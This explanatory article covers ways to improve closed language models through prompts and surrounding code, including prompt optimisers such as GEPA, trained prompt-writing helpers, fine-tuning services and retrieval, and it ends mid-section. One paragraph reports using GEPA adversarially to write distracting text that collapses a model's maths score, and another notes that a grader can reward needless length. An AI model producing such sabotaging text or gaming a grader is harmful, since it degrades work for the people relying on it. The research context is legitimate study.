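# Improving closed language models without fine-tuning: what prompts and surrounding code can and cannot do

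## What outside users can change in a closed model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights, first on large amounts of general text and then on narrower material that makes the model behave more like an assistant. After training, the weights do not change, no matter how many customers send the model questions.

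Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these open-weight models, run them and, within the terms of their licences, train them further. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access instead, and these models are called closed. Outsiders use a closed model through an app or an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one piece of software sends another a request and gets output back. A company that builds a product such as a legal assistant on a closed model usually uses the API.

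Companies that build on a closed model want it to do better at their own tasks than it does by default. Providers mostly block retraining of their strongest models, so people change what surrounds the model. They write better instructions, retrieve documents, add tools, or have the model make several attempts instead of one. Researchers disagree about how much this can achieve. Some think it can replace training, some expect it to help less as models get stronger, and others think lasting gains require an open-weight model that users can train.

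### One request, and a notation for it

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* gives an example of a complete API request, with a model's name, a question about today's weather in Boston, a description of a function that returns a city's current weather, and a setting that lets the model either call the function or not. The model has no weather data of its own. If it behaves as in the guide's training examples, it returns structured text with the function's name and the city. The customer's program then has to read that text, query a weather service, add the result to the conversation and send everything back in a second request to get an answer to the user's question.

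The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers, so here it covers the question, the tool description and, second time round, the weather report. The customer's program is the control code, or harness. Write M for the model, θ for its weights, π for the prompt and C for the control code. A system is then

$$S = (M_\theta,\ \pi,\ C).$$

For a given prompt the model defines a probability $p_\theta(y \mid \pi)$ for each possible output y, and a call to the API ordinarily returns one draw from that distribution, which is why the same request can produce two different answers. If T is the range of tasks that the customer cares about and s is a rule for scoring answers, the quality of the system is its average score:

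$$J(\theta, \pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\big[\,s(x, S(x))\,\big].$$

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, replacing its weights θ with new weights θ′. Inference means running a model rather than training it. Inference-only methods keep θ fixed and change something else.

| | What it is | In the weather example | Who can change it in a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
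| θ | The weights | The numbers behind the model's name | The provider, or a customer through the provider's fine-tuning service, if there is one |
| π | Instructions, examples, supplied documents, history | The question, the tool description, the weather report | The customer |
| C | Tools, memory, number of calls, checks on the output | The program that queries the weather service and sends the second request | The customer |

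π and C overlap somewhat. A tool is a piece of code, but its description is text in the prompt, and the code often fetches the documents that go into a prompt. Customers normally keep both π and C in their own files. OpenAI offered to store reusable prompts itself, but set 30 November 2026 as the end date for that service and told customers to move the text into their application code. Customers can also include settings in a request, although providers have begun to remove some of these and to hide the text of the model's reasoning.

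With θ fixed, no inference-only method can score higher than $\max_{\pi, C} J(\theta, \pi, C)$. The gap between a system's current score and this maximum is its headroom for such methods, and much of the dispute is about how large that gap is. The maximum depends on θ, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains on examples. The customer prepares a file of pairs, each with a prompt $x_i$ and the response $y_i$ that the model ought to give, and training shifts θ in many small steps so that those responses become more probable. In symbols, it lowers

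$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

usually going over the file several times; each pass is an epoch. OpenAI's guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. Anyone who sees no gain from fifty good ones should rethink the task or the prompt before collecting more. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* asks for 100 to 500. The jobs can be tiny: the specimen in OpenAI's guide makes ten passes over ten weather questions and finishes in about fifteen minutes. With too many passes the model starts to memorise the file without learning the task (overfitting), so OpenAI saves a copy after each epoch, keeps the last three, and advises customers to put some examples aside beforehand as a held-out set on which to compare the tuned model with the original.

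Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, recommends this method as the starting point for most projects. It works less well with models that reason before they answer, because the training pairs contain only final responses and the tuned model learns to skip the reasoning. Google Cloud has suggested turning the thinking budget off or down to its lowest level for tuned tasks. Losing the reasoning may not matter much on narrow tasks. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that training its smallest model of the time to moderate comments on internet forums raised classification accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens per query by 85%. Both figures come from the vendor, but the drop in tokens points to a general difference between θ and π. Instructions and examples in a prompt add expense and delay to every call, while a tuned model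 carries them in its weights.

Reinforcement fine-tuning does without ready-made answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program that gives each response a score r. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* lists style, accuracy and security among the things a grader can measure, and customers can combine several graders. The process alternates between two phases, which Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* labels sampling and training: the model writes responses to the prompts, and the weights then move so that the high-scoring ones become more probable. The quantity it tries to raise is

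$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big].$$

This method suits work whose results are easy to check but hard to write by hand, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. The training depends heavily on the grader, so if the grader accidentally rewards long answers, the model will learn to write needlessly long ones. Google Cloud's console therefore lets customers try a grader on sample prompts before they start a job.

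Both kinds of training can move every weight or only a few numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes the cheaper course. The weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it works on and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds as a correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 16 wide, they hold about 131,000 together, less than 1% as many. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less than full fine-tuning and needs less training data, but full fine-tuning can reach higher quality because it adjusts all the parameters. Customers who tune Gemini, Google's closed model family, face the same trade-off when they choose an adapter size. A larger adapter can learn harder tasks but needs more data and time. Google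 Cloud describes the output of tuning as a combination of the newly learned parameters and the original model. An adapter is thus a correction to one particular W, so it does nothing on its own and would only add noise to a successor's weights.

None of this gives the customer a copy of the model. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the job, keeps the tuned weights θ′ on its own servers and gives the customer a new model name to use in requests. In OpenAI's guide, little more than that name changes when the Boston question is sent to a tuned model. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Amazon's cloud service Bedrock trains a private copy of the base model for each customer, but that copy stays in Bedrock too. The provider also decides how long the tuned model stays available.

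### OpenAI's withdrawal

For a while OpenAI's customers could fine-tune its best general model. They could already fine-tune GPT-3 models through an early interface, and in August 2023, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced a replacement. The new service started with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI says thousands of organisations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models. A year later OpenAI added GPT-4o, then its flagship. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes how the software company Cosine trained GPT-4o on the work of real software engineers and reached 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, which was the best published score at the time.

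OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped taking them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. That sounded open-ended in May, but it no longer is. According to OpenAI, tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and of the reasoning model o4-mini were due to be retired on 23 October 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will follow on 14 January 2027, on three months' notice, along with their tuned versions. A model trained on the last permitted day would therefore have eight days of service, unless the customer can buy dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases. OpenAI recommends GPT-6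 Luna as the replacement for all four, but customers will not be able to fine-tune it on the platform. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports OpenAI's confirmation that it will add no new models there during the wind-down. The 2024 launch post still contains the statement that "fine-tuned models remain entirely under your control", which in context was about data privacy, but a notice dated 8 May 2026 above it now announces the wind-down.

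In May 2026, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 on its cloud as a private preview, open only to selected customers. OpenAI retires GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December 2026.

OpenAI's public notices give dates but no reasons. In an email to developers, which Sawers quotes, the company explained that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for the prompt-and-harness approach and so has an interest in the article's framing, but the quotation is clear. A developer who posted other lines of the email in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* confirms its dates.

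Everything beyond the email is guesswork. The same developer wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money. In a second thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user suspected a shortage of chips and thought the service might return once new data centres opened. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers cites, thinks that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money, and carries too much risk, for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, says a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition train more than ever, with their own specialists and hardware, while everyone else now improves the harness. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) accepts that the largest models keep getting better at more things, but adds that the big laboratories also train their own harness designs into their models, which makes those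 models harder to steer inside anyone else's harness.

OpenAI's stated reason is believable, but it rests on an uneven comparison. When the email went out, the models that a typical customer could tune dated from 2024 and April 2025, while GPT-5.5 was available only untuned. Customers who wanted the current generation had to give up fine-tuning, and each switch would have looked like a lost use case for tuning. Falling demand for tuned GPT-4.1 therefore doesn't show what tuning could have added to GPT-5.5.

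### Google and Anthropic

Google, by contrast, expanded tuning in the same months, though not for its top models. In the spring, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked on Google's developer forum where to move (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*), because Google was going to shut that model down on 17 June and no Gemini 3 model accepted training. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened in preview on 20 May, thirteen days after OpenAI's first cut-off. Reinforcement tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash followed in preview on 15 June, and supervised tuning of the same model a week later. Supervised tuning became generally available for both models and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 19 October, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google would have had little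 reason to build this if better base models had removed the demand for tuning.

Every model in that sequence is a Flash or Flash-Lite, the fast, inexpensive end of the range. The customer with the tuned Pro model could keep tuning only by switching to one of these lighter models. Google released four general Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November 2026, but had not announced tuning for any of them in its release notes up to 23 November. That may change, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had been on sale for eleven weeks before Google made it tunable.

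Anthropic has offered little fine-tuning. It let Amazon Bedrock customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in July 2024, and the feature became generally available that November in one US region. One selling point was that a fine-tuned Haiku could replace the larger, more expensive Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, on specialised work. As of 30 July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model customers could fine-tune, and only in that region.

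AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Claude Haiku as a "Legacy" model in the region from 10 March 2026, and AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. Sawers wrote in May that enterprises could still fine-tune Claude through Bedrock, but by AWS's dates this had not been true for new jobs since March. Haiku reached its end of life there on 10 September, and requests to it now fail unless a customer has a private arrangement. Unless AWS has added another Claude model since July, no public service for fine-tuning Claude remains. AWS says only that providers tend to drop a model once newer versions arrive, which does not explain why no newer Claude model replaced Haiku for fine-tuning.

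Some closed models can be fine-tuned. Google Cloud customers can train Gemini 3.8 Flash, and AWS's July list included several of Amazon's Nova models, which are also closed. Fine-tuning is unavailable mainly for the strongest closed models: the GPT-6 family, the current Claude line, and, so far, Gemini 4. A builder who wants the strongest model therefore has π and C to work with, and would have to start from a weaker model to get trained weights from a hosted service.

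## The case for prompts: searching for better instructions

On the most optimistic view, builders lose little by being able to change only the prompt π and the harness C. A large model has learnt far more in training than any single task needs, and much of what fine-tuning adds is telling the model which format to use, which rules apply and which strategy works. A page of text can do that too. Text is also easy to read and edit, and builders can apply it to a new model the day it comes out.

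### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Given three English sentences with French translations and a fourth without one, it would translate the fourth, with no change to its weights. On some tests GPT-3 came close to or beat models fine-tuned for the task, but on others it fell far short. In 2022, Google researchers tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples also spell out the reasoning between question and answer. Very large models then did much better on arithmetic word problems, while small ones gained little. Another team soon got much of the same gain without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.

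Current reasoning models learn during training to work through a problem before they answer, so the phrase now adds little. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, used it only to produce the baseline prompt they compared their own method with.

The wording of a prompt matters, and its effects are hard to predict. Work from 2021 cited by Sayana and colleagues found that rephrasing a prompt without changing its logic, or reordering its examples, could change scores substantially. Someone who tries five phrasings by hand will probably miss the best ones. Early prompt optimisers such as APE and OPRO therefore had a language model write many candidate instructions and kept the highest-scoring ones, as Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) describe in *RLPE*.

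### The search as an optimisation problem

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the system, which a grader then scores. Rollouts cost money and time, so a search has a budget of B rollouts. Prompt optimisation is then the problem

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ J(\theta, \pi, C)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{number of rollouts} \le B,$$

with θ and C fixed and J, as before, the average score over the tasks that matter to the customer. If the harness makes several model calls with different jobs, each call is a module with its own prompt, and π stands for the whole set. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem more generally and let θ vary as well. Reinforcement learning and prompt search then become two ways to raise the same J, and researchers can compare them rollout for rollout.

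Nobody can observe J directly. An optimiser estimates it from a limited number of attempts, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, work out what this does to the search. Suppose there are N candidate prompts and a single task, that the model solves the task with probability $p_n$ under prompt n, and that it makes M attempts with each prompt. The expected variance of the candidates' measured scores is

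$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\bar v}{M} \;+\; \sigma^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of $p_n(1-p_n)$ over the candidates and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true success rates $p_n$. The left-hand term is luck, and the right-hand term is the real difference between prompts. With two prompts that succeed 50% and 60% of the time and one attempt each, the luck term is 0.1225 and the real difference 0.0025, so noise outweighs signal by 49 to 1. With 128 attempts each, the signal is about 2.6 times the noise.

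Gao and colleagues measured how much a small open-weight model's scores varied between prompts and how much they varied by chance on two tests. On IFBench, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions such as using a given word at least three times, the prompts differed enough for a search to tell good ones from bad. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, chance variation was much larger than the differences between prompts. GEPA, the optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues built, improved scores on IFBench but not on AIME.

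Adding more maths problems made the search harder because prompts that helped on some problems hurt on others, which brought their average scores closer together. Gao and colleagues address this by searching only on the few tasks where the candidate prompts' scores differ most. Two problems from AIME 2024 were enough to find a prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests.

### How GEPA works

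GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) creates new prompts from earlier ones, using a rule about trade-offs called the Pareto front to choose which prompts to build on.

One system that Agrawal and colleagues improved with GEPA answers questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches with the user's question, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query, searches again and answers. The prompt for the second query starts out as one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA improves this prompt as follows.

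1. It divides the labelled examples into a feedback set to learn from and a selection set on which to compare prompts (150 and 300 examples for HotpotQA). It scores the starting prompts on the whole selection set.
2. It picks a parent from its pool of candidates and one module to work on. The modules take turns.
3. It runs the parent on three examples from the feedback set and records the full trace, which holds each module's input, reasoning and output. It also records the score and any comments from the grader. For HotpotQA the comments list the relevant documents that the searches have not yet found.
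4. A language model receives the module's current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments. Its task is to diagnose what went wrong and write a new prompt, including any specialised facts and any strategy that worked.
5. The system tries the new prompt on the same three examples. If the average has not risen, GEPA discards the prompt. If it has, GEPA scores the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
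6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA expanded the one-line prompt into a page of guidance, which explained that the second query has to find documents the first search missed. For example, if the summary covers a small civil parish and the question is about the population of the wider region, the query should be about the region, such as the Madeira archipelago. GEPA derived this rule from failed searches, not from example answers.

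The choice of parent in step 2 is the most original part. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the selection set four tasks, each with scores from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.450 |

A has the top score on tasks 1, 2 and 3, and C has the top score on task 4. GEPA therefore picks A as the next parent with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each leads. B has the highest average but leads on no task, so GEPA will not use it as a parent. C is poor overall, but its text evidently contains something useful for task 4, and a search that refined only the candidate with the best average would build on B and never on C. B stays in the pool, and GEPA would return it if the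 budget ran out now, because it makes the final choice by average score.

If a fourth prompt equalled A's 0.8 on task 1 but scored below A on the other tasks, it would share the lead on task 1. GEPA would still drop it as a parent, because A scores at least as well on every task.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about eight billion weights. GEPA gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts. The gain fell to 6.1 points when they instead always picked the prompt with the best average score, and to 5.1 points when they kept the top four prompts.

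GEPA can also merge candidates if the system has several modules. If one descendant of a candidate has a better prompt for writing queries and another has a better prompt for answering, GEPA combines the two prompts in a new candidate. If both descendants have changed the same module, it takes the version from the one with the higher score. Across six tasks, merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. The system had only one module on the two mathematics tests, so there was nothing to merge.

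### GEPA against reinforcement learning

GEPA became well known for its comparison with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each training task, twelve in most of these experiments, then changes the weights to make answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Agrawal and colleagues ran 500 training steps with four tasks per step, or 24,000 rollouts, and trained with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights. They also ran full fine-tuning on one task and found a similar gap.

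The six tasks are HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer (finding the documents that bear on a claim), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without leaking a user's private details), AIME 2025 and the mathematics part of LiveBench. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
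| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tasks. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA led by 6 points on average and by up to 19, on HotpotQA, and that it used up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

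The 35-fold saving in rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA kept searching after that and used 3,593 rollouts in total. Across all six tasks it averaged 3,936 rollouts, about a sixth of GRPO's total. IFBench is also weak evidence for GEPA, which gained under two points there while GRPO finished below the starting prompts. The gains on HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA are much stronger evidence.

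Agrawal and colleagues compared prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning only on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. On GPT-4.1 mini, the one closed model in their six-task tests, they compared their method only with other prompt optimisers. The results therefore show that good prompts can beat a moderate amount of reinforcement learning on a small model, but not whether they would do so on GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The training budget could also matter, since some recent projects use hundreds of thousands of rollouts, as Agrawal and colleagues note.

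AIME is the exception in the table, and it fits Gao and colleagues' analysis. Competition mathematics leaves little for a prompt to specify, and on AIME changing the weights gained about eleven points, while searching for a better prompt gained about five.

### GEPA against other prompt optimisers

MIPROv2 was the leading prompt optimiser when GEPA appeared. It searches over instructions and worked examples together. First it runs the system on training tasks and keeps successful attempts as candidate examples, and a language model proposes candidate instructions. In these experiments it had 18 sets of each. MIPROv2 then tries combinations, using Bayesian optimisation to decide what to try next. It keeps a statistical estimate of which choices tend to score well and updates the estimate after each trial. The search uses only the scores, which don't show why a combination did badly.

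Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA nearly the same rollout budget as MIPROv2 on each task. On average, GEPA led by 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.5 with GPT-4.1 mini. The lead of over 10 points reported in the abstract describes the best single tasks. In the abstract's example, a 12-point lead on AIME 2025 with Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 scored lower than the starting prompt.

With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the six-task average from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad, which has a model criticize an output and then revises the prompt to address the criticisms. GEPA's six searches cost $86 in total. Its prompts were up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include worked examples in every call. Earlier research had often found good examples more useful than good instructions. Agrawal and colleagues think this has changed because newer models follow instructions better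 and can diagnose their own mistakes.

GEPA's prompts also transferred between models. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written with and for Qwen3 8B, scores rose by 9.0 points on average, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad gained by searching on GPT-4.1 mini itself. So at least some of what the search found was knowledge about the tasks, which a builder could carry over to the next model, unlike an adapter from fine-tuning.

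Other researchers' results vary. *PrefPO* (2026), an earlier paper from the RLPE team, compares optimisers on nine tasks. Its own method led on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut the average response time by 30%. Part of the gain came from instructions about how to write the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, because the model had been solving some problems but losing the mark on presentation. This is a real improvement for a customer whose software needs answers in an exact form, but it does not mean the model got better at mathematics.

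Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA in reverse, to search for text that would make a model fail. They told it to keep the task intact and add distractions. The resulting prompt mixed remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into ordinary instructions, and it cut GPT-5 mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with a literal copy of the answer placeholder. Irrelevant text can evidently lower a score a lot, but this result is little evidence of how far good text could raise it above 76%.

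### Why a written trace might teach more than a score

Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's efficiency to the difference in what each method keeps from a rollout. Reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a number. A program that fails to compile gets 0, and so does one that compiles but returns the wrong result. The update ignores the compiler's message, which may name the faulty line. Pass-or-fail grading gives at most one bit of information per rollout, so GRPO has to compare thousands of attempts to find out which behaviors lead to success.

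GEPA keeps the error message, and the model that revises the prompt already knows what compiler errors mean, so it can turn one failure into a specific rule. In a system with several modules, the trace also shows which step failed. If the first search found the right article and the second query only repeated the user's question, the fault lies with the prompt for the second query, which could not be determined from a final score of 0.

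GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the selection set, which gives no new information about the task. Agrawal and colleagues counted only the rollouts on the feedback set and found that 79 to 737 were enough to reach GEPA's best prompts. In each search, a model rewrote a prompt 17 to 92 times.

A smaller experiment shows what detailed comments can add. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs (kernels) for an AMD chip, with up to ten attempts to fix each one. The programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Retrieving passages from the technical manuals raised this to 16.3%. GEPA, whose comments included compiler errors and the relevant manual sections, reached 30.5%. A single GEPA prompt with no retrieval at run time reached 26.9%. GEPA optimized its prompts on the same tasks used for scoring, so the experiment does not show how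 well they would work on new kernels.

GEPA's own results suggest a limit to this argument. A trace helps when its lesson can be written down, such as a formatting rule or the right target for a search. Skill at competition mathematics may not be something written advice can convey, and AIME was the task where GRPO did better than GEPA.

### Small models trained to write prompts

GEPA returns a prompt but learns nothing that would help with the next task. A builder can instead train a small helper model to write prompts for the closed model. Training changes the helper's weights, which the builder controls, so the builder needs only API access to the closed model.

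Sayana and colleagues, who work at Google Research, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the helper and used the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash as the frozen worker. Write φ for the helper's weights, $h_\phi$ for the distribution of prompts it writes, and R(π) for the worker's average score with prompt π. Training raises

$$G(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim h_\phi}\big[R(\pi)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h_\phi\,\|\,h_0),$$

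where $h_0$ is the helper before training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from $h_0$, and α sets its size.

In each training step of the full version of the method, the helper receives some earlier prompts with their scores and writes several new ones. The worker attempts a sample of tasks with each prompt. A third model compares the worker's answers with the correct ones and writes critiques of the errors. Prompts that score close to the best of the batch are stored with their critiques and shown to the helper in later steps. GRPO then updates the helper. In these experiments, training produced one fixed prompt per task, so the helper did not need to run afterward.

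They tested trained helpers on three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard and on two customer-service settings from τ-bench, where the model must make a series of correct tool calls. Only the pronoun and bracket results come from the full version with the store, and for the other three tasks the helper trained without the store.

| Task | Baseline prompt | GEPA | Trained helper |
|---|---|---|---|
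| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 57.1% | 63.9% | 65.4% |
| Finding the first error in a bracket-matching trace | 63.3% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Deducing who is lying | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% |
| Shop orders | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Airline bookings | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

The bracket task shows what the helper learnt. The worker gets a string of brackets and someone's step-by-step attempt to match them, and has to find the first wrong step. An early prompt told the worker it was an expert verifier and scored 63%, partly because the worker relied on the attempt it was supposed to check. A prompt from the middle of training told the worker to match the brackets independently and scored 82%. The final prompt added a warning that the attempt might contain characters that are not in the original string, and scored 91%.

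The reasoning test sets are small, with fewer than 50 examples for the bracket and lying tasks and fewer still for the pronoun task, where the helper's lead over GEPA is within the noise. The gains were also smaller when the prompts were transferred to other models. On the bracket task, the prompts for Flash raised the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80% and Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5%. Outsiders would also need a helper they can train to copy the method, which in practice means an open-weight model.

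Sayana and colleagues also trained a helper without the store on the bracket and pronoun tasks, which partially tests the argument about written traces. Training took 102 steps with the store and 195 without it on the bracket task, and 75 and 180 steps on the pronoun task. Final scores were less than three points higher with the store. The faster training is consistent with the claim that text speeds up learning, but the store also gives the helper a memory of earlier prompts, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

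Singhal and colleagues trained a helper model that works more like a human prompt engineer. Their method, RLPE, shows a model with nine billion weights ten traces of another model's attempts, marked right or wrong, and has it write one reusable prompt. The only reward is the score that the prompt earns. Each training run included 12,800 attempts at writing a prompt, and each well-formed prompt was tested on ten questions, so a run needed roughly 128,000 answers from the task model, compared with the few thousand rollouts per task that GEPA used. The task model was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that is cheap to run.

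On the Enigmata puzzles, gpt-oss-20b scored 51.6% with the trained helper's prompts, 44.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol's and 41.4% with Claude Opus 5's. The helper's prompts also beat those from both models, as well as those from GEPA and TextGrad, on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. On PlanBench, which tests block stacking, Claude's prompts were clearly better than the helper's (58.1% against 46.6%), and GEPA's reached 50.8%. On JustLogic, a logic test that none of the helpers had trained on, GEPA's prompts reached 65.5% and the helpers' between 53.0% and 54.4%.

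The results on closed models were poor. The Enigmata helper wrote new prompts for each of several models after seeing that model's own traces. gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points on average, but GPT-5 nano gained 1.2, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7. A helper may therefore learn the weaknesses of the particular model it trains with, so a builder who needs prompts for a closed model would do best to train against that model, which means paying for the API calls.

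Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, have the helper write advice for every request. This takes an extra model call each time, but the advice can fit the request. They estimate that training against a frontier model would take 32,000 calls and thousands of dollars, so they trained the helper with cheap models and then switched to expensive ones.

On a set of tax calculations, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test set had only 25 cases. The advisor also raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 76.8%, while GEPA's prompt lowered it to 58.4%. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, the advisor helped GPT-5 much less than GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini improved from 33.1 to 45.8 on a scale of similarity to a reference translation, but GPT-5 already scored 46.2 without help and rose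 only to 47.8. On MATH-500, the advisor gave no significant gain even for GPT-4o mini.

Asawa and colleagues also compared their method with directly training the model that does the work, using the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B on the Kalamang task. The untrained model scored 31.2. A trained advisor with three billion weights raised the score to 39.0, and reinforcement learning on the model's own weights raised it to 42.4, so the advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training. They expected direct training to work better wherever the weights are available, and proposed the advisor for cases where they are not.

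## The case for orchestration: tools, memory and repeated calls around the model

A prompt optimiser such as GEPA rewrites the prompt π but leaves the control code C unchanged. Changing the prompt alone cannot let a model see a company's current stock list, run the program it has just written or compare its answer with nine others. Code outside the model has to do these things, and writing that code is called orchestration. Its advocates treat the model as one component of a larger program and expect much of the remaining improvement to come from the other components.

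### Documents, tools and notes

Retrieval supplies knowledge the model lacks. A model's weights reflect text from before a cut-off date, and they normally hold nothing from a customer's private files. A retrieval program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and copies the best ones into the prompt. BM25, a standard method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a separate model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

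Retrieval works well when the missing thing is a fact that someone has written down, as in the chip manuals of GEPA's kernel experiment. It helps less reliably with reasoning. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with a library of more than 500,000 solved problems. Without the library, the models averaged 34.1%. One solved example chosen by dense retrieval left the average almost unchanged at 34.4%, and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 4.3 points. Five examples raised the average to 38.1%, and BM25 raised it to 37.5%. Some models did worse with random examples than with none, including GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 5.8 points.

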